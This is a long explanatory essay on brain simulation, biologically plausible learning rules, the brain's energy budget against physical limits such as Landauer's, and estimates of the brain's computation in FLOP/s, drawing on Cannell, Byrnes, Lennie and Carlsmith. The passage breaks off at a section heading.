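Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has proved hard to simulate. Biologists published a hand-drawn map of its nervous system in 1986, with about 5,000 synapses according to Scientific American. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the animal, with little success. However, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models based on the connectome, placed in simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. OpenWorm's *Neural Circuit Architecture and Multi-Level Framework* (2026), a design document from a long-running simulation project, sets the goal of matching a real worm's movement to within 15%, which is modest because worms also feed, mate and learn.

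The worm's neurons are a poor fit for spiking units, which is part of the difficulty. OpenWorm gives them graded synapses, reasoning that they do not fire spikes. Peptides also carry signals between many neurons that share no synapse. Two preprints summarised on The Transmitter's *C. elegans* page found that the synaptic map looks little like a map of which neurons influence which, but can still help predict activity. These findings are compatible, because a wiring map can rule out many possible models without being a good model itself. The missing quantities have to come from recordings, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that the existing datasets are too small for that.

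The contrast between the worm and fly models arises partly because researchers test them on different tasks. The fly models did best on short routes from a sense organ to a muscle through strong chemical synapses, and failed where electrical junctions, ongoing activity or peptides mattered. Nobody has shown that they would do better than the worm models at reproducing an animal's whole range of behaviour.

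Lifelike movement is weak evidence in any case. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although the worm has no legs. The trained network could make up for wiring that had nothing to do with walking. This objection is weaker against Minnick and colleagues, who trained nothing and compared the real wiring with shuffled versions.

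### When brain-like wiring helps a network learn

Wiring that suits an animal may be of no use to an engineer. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used the worm's wiring diagrams, or connectomes, as reservoirs. These are networks with fixed internal connections, where training adjusts only a small output stage that reads the network's activity. On the chosen tasks, randomised networks of the same size often did better than the worm's own wiring. The results also varied with the worm's age and the mapping method. Worms don't perform these tasks, and the network's units were not worm neurons, so the study shows only that evolved wiring has no general advantage outside the animal.

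Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, varied the wiring and the units separately. They built networks of ELM neurons, the compact model with slowly fading memory units that had imitated a cortical cell. Giving each neuron more memory units makes it more powerful without changing its connections. The brain-like wiring followed a general pattern rather than a connectome. In a task with spoken digits, each neuron received input from a band of neighbouring sound frequencies, as neurons in the auditory system do. In a task with hand gestures, each received input about one direction of motion. The comparison networks had the same number of inputs, chosen at random.

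The brain-like wiring gave higher accuracy on both tasks at every network size tested. But the advantage shrank as the researchers made the neurons more powerful. For spoken digits it disappeared at the largest number of memory units, but for gestures a small gap remained. The wiring pattern also had to suit the task. Scrambling the order of the frequencies removed the benefit, and sorting inputs by direction of motion did not help with pictures whose motion carried no information about the object.

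This makes it risky to judge the brain's wiring by testing it with simple units, because they need well-chosen inputs, while more powerful units can learn to pick out what they need. If cortical neurons are as capable as the single-cell studies suggest, some of the wiring that helps a network of simple units may matter less to a brain, and may exist for other reasons, such as reducing the total length of connections. But Adorante and colleagues tested only one family of neuron models on a few small tasks, and trained all of them with methods that brains may not use.

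Rules of this kind may also be the part of brain wiring most worth copying in artificial networks. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* describes a "genomic bottleneck": animals inherit useful circuits through a genome far too small to list every connection. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, which leaves less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each. The genome has room for a rule such as "connect to neighbouring frequencies" but not for a table of weights, so most of the detail in a human brain must come from development and learning.

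### Backpropagation and local learning

Nearly all current AI learns by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output. In a chain of two connections without nonlinear functions, an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight w₁ of 0.5 and then by a weight w₂ of 2, which gives an output of 1. If the target is 1.4, the output is 0.4 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ rises by the learning rate times the error times the signal arriving at that connection, or 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. The change to w₁ is also multiplied by w₂, so w₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 × 2 = 0.08. If w₂ were negative, the same error would require lowering w₁.

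In a larger network, the error assigned to a unit inside it is

e = f′(u) × Σ wₖeₖ

where u is the unit's summed input, f′ is the slope of its function f at that point, eₖ is the error of each unit that it feeds, and wₖ is the weight of that connection. A computer simply reads wₖ from memory. No known mechanism lets one synapse copy the strength of another synapse further along the pathway, a difficulty called the weight transport problem. Timing causes further trouble, because the error becomes available only after the signal has crossed the whole network, by which time the neurons may be responding to something else.

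Simpler learning rules avoid both problems but achieve less. A synapse can strengthen whenever the neurons on both sides are active, without any error signal. Dopamine can add information about whether an action turned out well, but the signal is too slow and widespread to single out the synapses responsible.

von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, review models in which separate parts of one neuron supply the missing signal. In the simplest, ordinary inputs arrive on a dendrite, while teaching inputs near the cell body push the neuron towards a target. Each synapse on the dendrite changes by

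Δw ∝ (r − p) × r_pre

where r is the neuron's actual firing rate, p is the rate that the dendrite alone would produce, and r_pre is the firing rate of the neuron on the other side of the synapse. Suppose the dendrite alone would produce 10 spikes a second and the teaching input raises this to 14. The active synapses then strengthen until the dendrite produces 14 by itself. Every quantity in the rule is present in the cell or at the synapse.

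Neurons deep inside a network receive no direct teaching signal. Some models therefore compute each neuron's error in its apical dendrite, which receives feedback from higher areas. This feedback combines the higher area's expected activity with a correction. Local inhibitory neurons learn to reproduce the expected part and subtract it, so if the feedback is 12 and the expected part is 10, an error of 2 remains in the dendrite.

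Other models use the bursts of pyramidal neurons to signal error. If a neuron normally turns 20% of its spikes into bursts, 50 spikes should give 10 bursts. When feedback to the apical dendrite raises this to 14, the four extra bursts strengthen the recently active synapses. Fewer than 10 bursts would weaken them. Facilitating synapses pass on mainly the bursts, while depressing synapses respond about equally to bursts and single spikes, so one axon can carry the neuron's error to some cells and its activity to others.

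Researchers have shown this kind of learning only in simulations, most of them simplified. Burst models that simulate individual spikes have learned exclusive-or and other very small tasks, but researchers had to replace the spikes with smooth firing rates before the models could classify images. Subtracting feedback in the dendrite requires inhibitory neurons to match pyramidal cells more closely than seems realistic, and it may not carry useful errors across more than two brain areas. Most of these models also need feedback connections that mirror the forward ones. Fixed random feedback works surprisingly well in shallow networks but poorly in deep ones, and the proposed methods for learning the right feedback are also only models.

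Recordings support some parts of these models. Bursts driven by dendrites affect how nearby synapses change, and in one set of recordings from living animals the share of bursts resembled a signal of detection errors. But von Hünerbein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured whether dendrites learn to predict the cell body's activity in the way the simplest rule requires, or confirmed that explicit error signals travel across several areas of cortex. The calcium recordings from awake mice also challenge these models. Dendrites and cell bodies were nearly always active together, which makes it hard to see how dendrites could carry a separate error signal, unless it was too small for the imaging to detect.

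Their claim that dendritic compartments are "necessary" for powerful local learning therefore goes beyond the evidence. They themselves list alternatives, including calcium levels within the cell and separate phases of activity for predictions and targets. The models show only that an unusual feature of neurons could make gradient-based learning possible with local signals. If so, the brain might learn in much the same way as an artificial network, even though its units are very different.

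### Cannell, Byrnes and the cortex's algorithm

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, disagree about whether the cortex does anything fundamentally different from deep learning. They agree that the cortex, working with the cerebellum, basal ganglia and thalamus, is a general-purpose learning system. Cannell, who also argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, thinks the cortex does nothing fundamentally different. Cannell thinks current networks already have a complete set of basic operations, and what remains is to find better and more efficient things to build from them. Byrnes thinks there is a fundamental difference but won't explain what it is, out of concern that the explanation could be dangerous.

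Cannell's argument about basic operations is true, but it isn't evidence about which algorithm the cortex runs, because a set of operations that can compute anything can also carry out an algorithm quite unlike deep learning. Byrnes's position is even harder to assess because the reasons for it are private. The disagreement matters for energy because it affects how much computing hardware a machine would need to match a person. If Byrnes is right, the operations that today's networks use are a poor guide to what the brain's method would need on a chip.

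Researchers compare artificial networks with brain recordings by showing a person and a network the same pictures or sentences. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to the signal at each recording site, then test how well it predicts the signal for new pictures or sentences. Networks trained to recognise objects or predict words do well on these tests, although nobody designed them to resemble a brain. This similarity might seem to favour Cannell.

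Byrnes thinks this is weaker evidence than it appears, and the main criticism of the scores supports that view. A network can predict a brain area's activity by responding to a different feature, if the two features occur together in the test material. Suppose a brain area responds to an animal's shape and a network responds to the texture of its coat. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes nearly always come with cat fur. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the network can explain 81% of the variation in the brain area without representing shape. The prediction would fail on pictures that pair a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Similarly, a language model and a brain may both respond to how common a word is but handle its meaning differently.

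Fitting the weights also hides differences in organisation. If a network's detectors for upward and downward motion swapped places, its score would stay the same, because the fit can use whichever units help. The test is stricter for the fly models, because each unit stands for a known cell and can be checked against that cell. Shiu and colleagues could also switch the same neurons on or off in the model and in the animal, and see whether the same behaviour followed.

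## Where the brain's 20 watts go, and how close that is to physical limits

Researchers can work out how a brain uses its energy without knowing which algorithm it runs. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's power at about 17 watts, a little below the usual figure of 20. Nearly all of it comes from glucose, which cells break down to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their machinery. One molecule of glucose yields 30 to 32 molecules of ATP, which carry roughly half of its energy. The rest becomes heat during the conversion, so only about 10 of the 20 watts reach the cells' pumps and other machinery.

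### Pumping the ions back

A neuron pays for a spike mostly afterwards, when its pumps restore the ion concentrations on either side of the membrane. The main pump uses one ATP to push three sodium ions out of the cell. The smallest amount of sodium that a spike needs follows from the charge on the membrane:

Q = C × V

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt, and V is the height of the spike. With a typical capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre and a spike of 100 millivolts, about 6,200 sodium ions must enter through each square micrometre of membrane. Pumping them out takes about 2,100 ATP molecules.

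Real spikes use more than this because potassium starts to leave the cell while sodium is still coming in, and the two flows partly cancel. In the squid's giant axon, four times the minimum amount of sodium enters. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, applied this factor to rodent neurons. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that spikes took 47% of its signalling energy and currents at the receiving side of synapses took 34%.

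Later recordings showed that pyramidal neurons let in only 24% more sodium than the minimum needed for a spike. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) therefore replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24. If the old budget is 100 units, this cuts the energy used by spikes from 47 units to about 15 and the total to about 68. Synaptic currents now make up 50% of the total, although their estimated energy use has not changed.

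| Share of energy use in grey matter | Attwell and Laughlin (signalling only) | Howarth and colleagues (signalling only) | Jamadar and colleagues (all uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents at receiving synapses | 34% | 50% | 49% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Upkeep | not counted | not counted | 11% |

Upkeep, such as replacing worn-out molecules and moving supplies along the axon, is the least certain item. Howarth and colleagues assumed that it takes 25% of all the energy, but cite estimates of up to 50% for the whole brain. Their total is 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of rat cortex per minute, while measurements give 33 to 50, and they think upkeep is the most likely reason for the gap. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) measured upkeep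 more directly by blocking one process at a time in brain slices from young rats and recording how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that give a cell its shape accounted for 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen use, and making fats for 18%. A growing brain probably uses more energy for construction than an adult one, so these shares may not apply to adults.

The estimate of the energy used to recycle transmitter may also be too low. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, nerve terminals quickly become much worse at retrieving used vesicles when researchers stop ATP production.

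Other tissue uses its energy differently. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons, Jamadar and colleagues attribute 58% of the energy to resting potentials and only 18% to signalling. In the cerebellar cortex, each granule cell uses about one-sixtieth as much energy as a Purkinje cell, but granule cells are so numerous that they account for 67% of the signalling energy, mostly to maintain their resting potentials. Dividing 20 watts by the number of synaptic events therefore overstates the energy each event uses, because the brain would use much of that energy even without those events.

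### How many spikes the cortex can afford

*Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, notes that the original budget assumed an average of four spikes per neuron per second. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) instead started from the energy that human cortex receives and calculated how many spikes it could support.

Lennie estimated that the average human pyramidal neuron has 17,500 synapses, half of which fail to release transmitter on any given spike, 100 millimetres of axon inside the grey matter, and 10 millimetres of dendrite. On these figures, one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of this energy goes to the currents that the spike causes in other cells, and about a third goes to carrying the spike along the axon.

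From measurements of glucose use, Lennie estimated that the whole cortex makes 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute. Half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, powers the sodium pumps. Maintaining the resting potentials of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 0.39 × 10²¹ for the pumping that follows spikes. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, at 2.2 billion ATP of pumping per spike, this pays for

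0.39 × 10²¹ / (60 × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal is 10 spikes within 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and then only if all the others stay silent.

The figure is sensitive to its assumptions because it depends on the small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps receive 40% of the ATP instead of 50%, the rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all lowered the energy needed for spikes or raised the energy available, and got 0.94. The calculation predates the correction for mammalian spikes, but applying that correction to the energy used to carry each spike only raises the rate from 0.16 to about 0.22.

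Recordings usually give higher rates. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites rodent data with averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second and a range from 0.15 to 16. Species differences may explain part of the gap, since a gram of human cortex uses about a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. Lennie also points out that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones, so recordings overstate the average. An average between 0.1 and 1 spike per second seems most likely for human cortex. Any count of the brain's operations depends on the rate used, because four spikes per second gives 25 times as many synaptic events as 0.16.

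Low firing rates make sense for an animal that has to find its own food. According to an analysis by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, described in Quanta Magazine, a neuron would send the most information per second by firing about 250 times a second, but the most information per molecule of ATP by firing fewer than 10 times a second.

### Computation, communication and rest

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the energy that human cortex uses for computing from the energy it uses to send the results elsewhere. They counted the combining of inputs within a neuron as computation, and spikes and transmitter release as communication. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* reports their totals as 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, a ratio of 35. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to heat lost in making ATP,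 to upkeep and to other parts of the brain.

In the budget by Howarth and colleagues, by contrast, the currents in receiving neurons in rodent cortex use more energy than spikes, transmitter release and recycling combined. Human axons are longer, which explains some of the disagreement, but the ratio clearly also depends on what is counted as computation. Dividing the brain's operations by 0.1 watts instead of 20 would make it look 200 times more efficient, but using the lower figure would be a fair comparison only with a chip whose wires and memory used no energy.

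The finding that effortful thought adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use is easy to misread in a similar way. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that used PET scans, which track a slightly radioactive form of glucose as it collects in active cells, and fMRI scans, which track changes in blood flow and oxygen. *The restless brain* traces the observation back more than fifty years and reports that the increase is often less than 5%. Changes in one region can be much larger. According to Lennie, the visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering pattern. The brain's total energy use changes little because a task engages a limited part of the brain while some other regions become less active.

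That extra watt excludes some of the energy used for thinking, because a resting person still remembers, plans and daydreams while the brain regulates the body. *The restless brain* attributes 60 to 80% of the brain's energy to signalling driven by spikes, though it advises caution about that figure. The background activity may also make quick responses possible. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would save energy but respond slowly when a task began. Unlike a chip's idle power, which does no work, the brain's resting power includes some of what a task relies on, so subtracting it would understate the energy the task uses.

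### The Landauer ceiling

None of these budgets shows whether a better design could do the same work with less. Physics sets one firm minimum, the Landauer limit on the heat that erasing a bit must release. Before erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state whatever it held before. The number of possible states has halved, and thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this by absorbing heat of at least

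kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the body's temperature in kelvins. Dividing the brain's power by this energy gives

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

With the 12 watts that Stiefel and Coggan use, the result is 4 × 10²¹.

This number is an upper bound, because erasing more bits would produce more heat than the brain gives off. The actual number could be far lower. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, the bound allows 7 million to 70 million erasures per event, and nothing known about synapses suggests that they erase anywhere near that many bits. The physical limit also applies only to erasure, so in principle a computer that never discarded information could do any number of operations without having to give off this heat, though there is no evidence that brains work this way.

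In 1998, Simon Laughlin and two colleagues measured the gap in the blowfly's eye. They recorded how much information the cells' graded voltages carried and calculated how much ATP the ion flows consumed. Sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10⁴ ATP molecules. Sending it as a voltage within a light-sensitive cell or an interneuron, or as spikes, took 10⁶ to 10⁷ molecules. One ATP molecule releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 28 times the Landauer limit, so these cells used roughly 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁸ times the minimum energy per bit.

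They also found that weak, low-capacity pathways use less energy per bit than strong ones. Each extra bit of precision takes more energy than the one before, so spreading a message over many weak pathways saves energy. This may be one reason why brains have so many unreliable synapses.

The gap does not prove that neurons are wasteful, because the Landauer limit leaves out the energy needed to send signals over a distance, quickly and reliably. How much of the gap a better design could close depends on how much of that energy is unavoidable. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual reference points that current hardware is far from reaching, and argues that comparisons need explicit conventions about boundaries, noise and energy use.

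### Cannell's practical limit

Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional computer of its size could achieve. He considers the Landauer limit alone the wrong standard because a useful computer also needs energy to keep errors rare and to move signals from place to place, so his estimate includes both.

The argument starts with reliability. A stored bit keeps its value because an energy barrier E separates its two states, and random heat motion sometimes carries it over the barrier. The chance of an error is

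α = e^(−E/kT)

If the barrier E is kT ln 2, the error probability α is one half and the bit is useless. An electronvolt, the energy one electron gains from one volt, is about 54 times this Landauer limit. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts gives errors about 2% of the time, and a barrier of one electronvolt gives about 6 errors in 10¹⁷.

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a bit uses one barrier's worth of energy to pass through each tile. Reliable signalling then takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly 10⁹ metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If they carry 10 bits a second, the minimum power is 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

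Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell assumes that a synaptic event is equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication. Because random errors average out slowly, a signal with β bits of precision needs about 2^(2β) charged particles, or 65,000 for 8 bits, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each event uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second use 0.1 to 1 watt. Wires and synapses together therefore need up to about 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell takes as the brain's actual power.

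The synaptic part of this looks weakest. A synapse probably stores fewer than 5 bits, and a single event reveals almost none of them. At 4.7 bits, the formula gives fewer than 700 particles and about a hundredth of the energy needed at 8 bits. Cannell defends 8 bits partly because artificial networks need about that much precision to learn from many small, noisy changes. That is a reason to store a weight precisely, but it doesn't require every event to use the full precision.

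The wire estimate also assumes a high rate of signalling. A neuron that fires 0.16 times a second can send at most about 2 bits a second, even if its spike times are precise to a millisecond. That rate would lower Cannell's estimate from 1 watt to about 0.2 watts. However, real axons use close to the energy he predicts. Lennie's figures, corrected for mammalian spikes, imply that carrying a spike takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre of axon, only twice Cannell's minimum for one reliable bit. A spike's timing can carry several bits, so some axons may use less energy per bit than that minimum, which would mean it is not a true lower limit.

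### The prize contest

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by the analysis but felt unable to judge it, offered $250 for a serious check of its technical claims, and Cannell offered to match the prize. Several people with training in physics joined the resulting debate on the forum LessWrong, and most of their objections were about the wires.

Steven Byrnes argued that a wire is not a row of separate bits. Copying a bit from one memory cell to another uses energy because the pair starts in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) and ends in one of two (00 or 11). Two neighbouring points on a metal wire always have practically the same voltage, so they never occupy four combinations and there is nothing to erase. A contestant called spxtr, a physicist working on nanoelectronics, added that the one-nanometre tile was arbitrary, and that engineers would have known for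 a century if sending a bit through each nanometre of wire took as much energy as Cannell said.

Cannell replied that his model predicts the energy that real chips use to send signals along their wires, and that so close a match could hardly be luck. Another participant agreed that the match was too good to be a coincidence, but suspected that it came from the units in the calculation and not from a correct model. The standard formula for the energy lost in charging a wire points the same way:

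energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Most wires have a capacitance of around 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, almost regardless of their thickness. At one volt, signalling therefore takes about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per nanometre, close to Cannell's figure. At a tenth of a volt, it takes a hundredth of that, whereas in Cannell's model the saving is only tenfold. The model therefore matches chips at their normal voltages, but this doesn't show that those voltages are necessary. Ordinary network cable is a counterexample to Cannell's limit. A 100-metre copper link that carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction uses 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre. Such cable is far too thick to pack into a brain or a chip, and Cannell argues that signalling below his limit takes too much space or time.

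Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could improve very suddenly, objected to the synapses instead. Each synaptic event uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump or carry back, and every step gives off heat. He could not see how this could be close to the most efficient way to think. Cannell answered that the numbers look wasteful only if a synapse does something trivial. In his view, a single tiny synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies by it, and updates it. But that explains why a synapse might need many particles only if it needs the precision. Another participant also pointed out that modeling a synapse may take much more computation than the synapse contributes.

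Others disputed how much energy reliability requires. A device needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit safely, but it doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat whenever the bit changes. The contestant DaemonicSigil calculated that reliable erasure is possible with much less energy than Cannell had claimed. Cannell meant the limits from the start for conventional machines that don't recover energy this way, so the two sides were partly discussing different machines.

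John Wentworth found a separate fault in Cannell's argument that a smaller brain would overheat. Cannell used the formula for an object that cools only by radiating into empty space, but blood cools a brain, and air or liquid cools a chip. Cannell said the formula was only a starting point and little else depended on it.

The debate ended without agreement. Two participants signalled that they wanted to stop, and Gietelink Oldenziel had said from the start that the prize would reward contributions that deepened the argument, whoever was right. Much of Cannell's case still holds as a description of conventional hardware, since existing chips do lose most of their energy in wires and brains do keep the energy use of their wiring low. But the objections seriously weaken the claim that physics forbids much greater efficiency.

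### What it would mean for AI

Cannell cares about the limit because it affects how fast AI could progress. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving a millionfold after machines had matched people. At the usual pace that might take two decades, but AI systems that designed their own chips could do it much faster, causing a sudden rise in capability called a hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limit, a machine that matched it would have little room left to improve. Cannell estimated that graphics processors were only 10 to 100 times above their own limit, and so expected a slower takeoff.

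The brain's efficiency alone does not support this inference. Wentworth replied that evolution faced constraints that engineers can ignore, above all a very small supply of energy. A bird flies efficiently, but a jet that uses far more energy can still be faster and more useful. Capability can also rise without better hardware. Several commenters pointed to exceptional scientists, whose brains use about as much power as anyone else's. Cannell thought that the main obstacle was ignorance of the brain's algorithms, and that if we understood them, about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 human-like minds at roughly a kilowatt each. That is 100 times the power he assigns to a brain, but he did not expect it to prevent billions of such minds from running.

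Byrnes thought energy efficiency hardly mattered to the question. A machine that matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, well below the minimum wage where Byrnes lives. Byrnes also expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and would matter for other machines at a large enough scale. He estimated that the world generates less than 5 terawatts, enough to run at most 250 million of the 20-kilowatt machines.

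Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, questions the starting point that Cannell and Byrnes share. An AI that does not imitate a brain might work directly with compact, high-level representations instead of reproducing billions of neural firings. Its energy needs would then have little to do with the brain's, so we could not work out how much power it must use even if we knew exactly how close the brain is to the physical limit.

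## Comparing energy per operation

Anyone can calculate a chip's operations per joule from the speed and power its maker publishes. Researchers have measured the brain's power but not its speed, because nobody knows what its basic operations are. They have to use an estimate of how much arithmetic would be enough to do what the brain does. The fullest attempt is a survey by Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts and warns that little of the evidence is conclusive.

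### Building a FLOP/s figure from synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's parts. For the signals at synapses, the formula is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. He bases the spike rate mainly on the brain's limited energy supply.

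In the simplest model, each event takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOPs. Of these, 40 come from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for modeling how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest are a margin for anything else the simple model leaves out.

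The product ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Uncertainty about the number of synapses and how often spikes reach them accounts for a factor of 100 in that range, and the choice of model accounts for another factor of 100. Carlsmith guesses that learning would also take no more than 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, but he considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

### Firing decisions and dendrites

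A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires, which can take about as much arithmetic as simulating the synapses. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but simulations usually update every neuron 1,000 times a second or more, whereas a synapse needs a calculation only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most.

The number of operations in each update depends on the neuron model. An artificial unit that sets negative totals to zero needs one FLOP for that step, so 100 billion units updated 100 times a second need 10¹³ FLOP/s. A simplified spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a 1952 set of equations for the ion channels that produce a spike, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley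 model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

None of these models includes dendrites. To estimate what dendrites would add, Carlsmith uses an argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. If each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear function takes ten, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, takes 10 × (100 + 10) FLOPs in the branches and 10 + 10 at the cell body, for a total of 1,120, or 11% more. Each extra branch adds 11 FLOPs, and a tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so dendrites would raise the total at most about elevenfold.

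Carlsmith points out that this argument assumes the computer adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas his estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses receive an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the neuron had 100 branches and the computer recalculated all of them every millisecond, the branches would take 1,000 FLOPs, a thousand times as much as the synapses. The brain would then need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows each neuron between 100 and a million FLOP/s, which just covers this case.

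Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. His median estimate for one type of brain-like model is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His most striking evidence for a much higher figure was the convolutional network that imitates a rat neuron, but he rightly suspected that a smaller network might be enough.

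### Estimates that start elsewhere

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a task that machines can already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs 10⁹ FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain then depends on how much of the brain's work the network does and how much larger it would have to be to see as well as a person. If it does a tenth of the visual cortex's work and needs to be ten times larger, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If it does 1% of the work of the primary visual cortex (the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) and needs to be 1,000 times larger, the estimate is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

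These fractions are close to guesswork. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

Estimates from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, also depend heavily on how one defines the task. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Networks that predict the retina's spikes need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

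The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, treats neurons as points in a network and estimates that spikes cross the links between them 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. Supercomputers can perform 500 to 600 FLOPs for each link they cross in a standard test, so a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for a brain to share it.

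Carlsmith's remaining method uses the Landauer limit to cap how many bits the brain can erase per second. This doesn't help compare efficiency, because dividing that cap by the brain's 20 watts just gives back the Landauer limit. An early estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle has the same problem. One approach in *Brain limits* divides the brain's 25 watts by the energy of one basic operation, so it assumes the number of operations per joule rather than measuring it.

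### Why forecasters wanted the number

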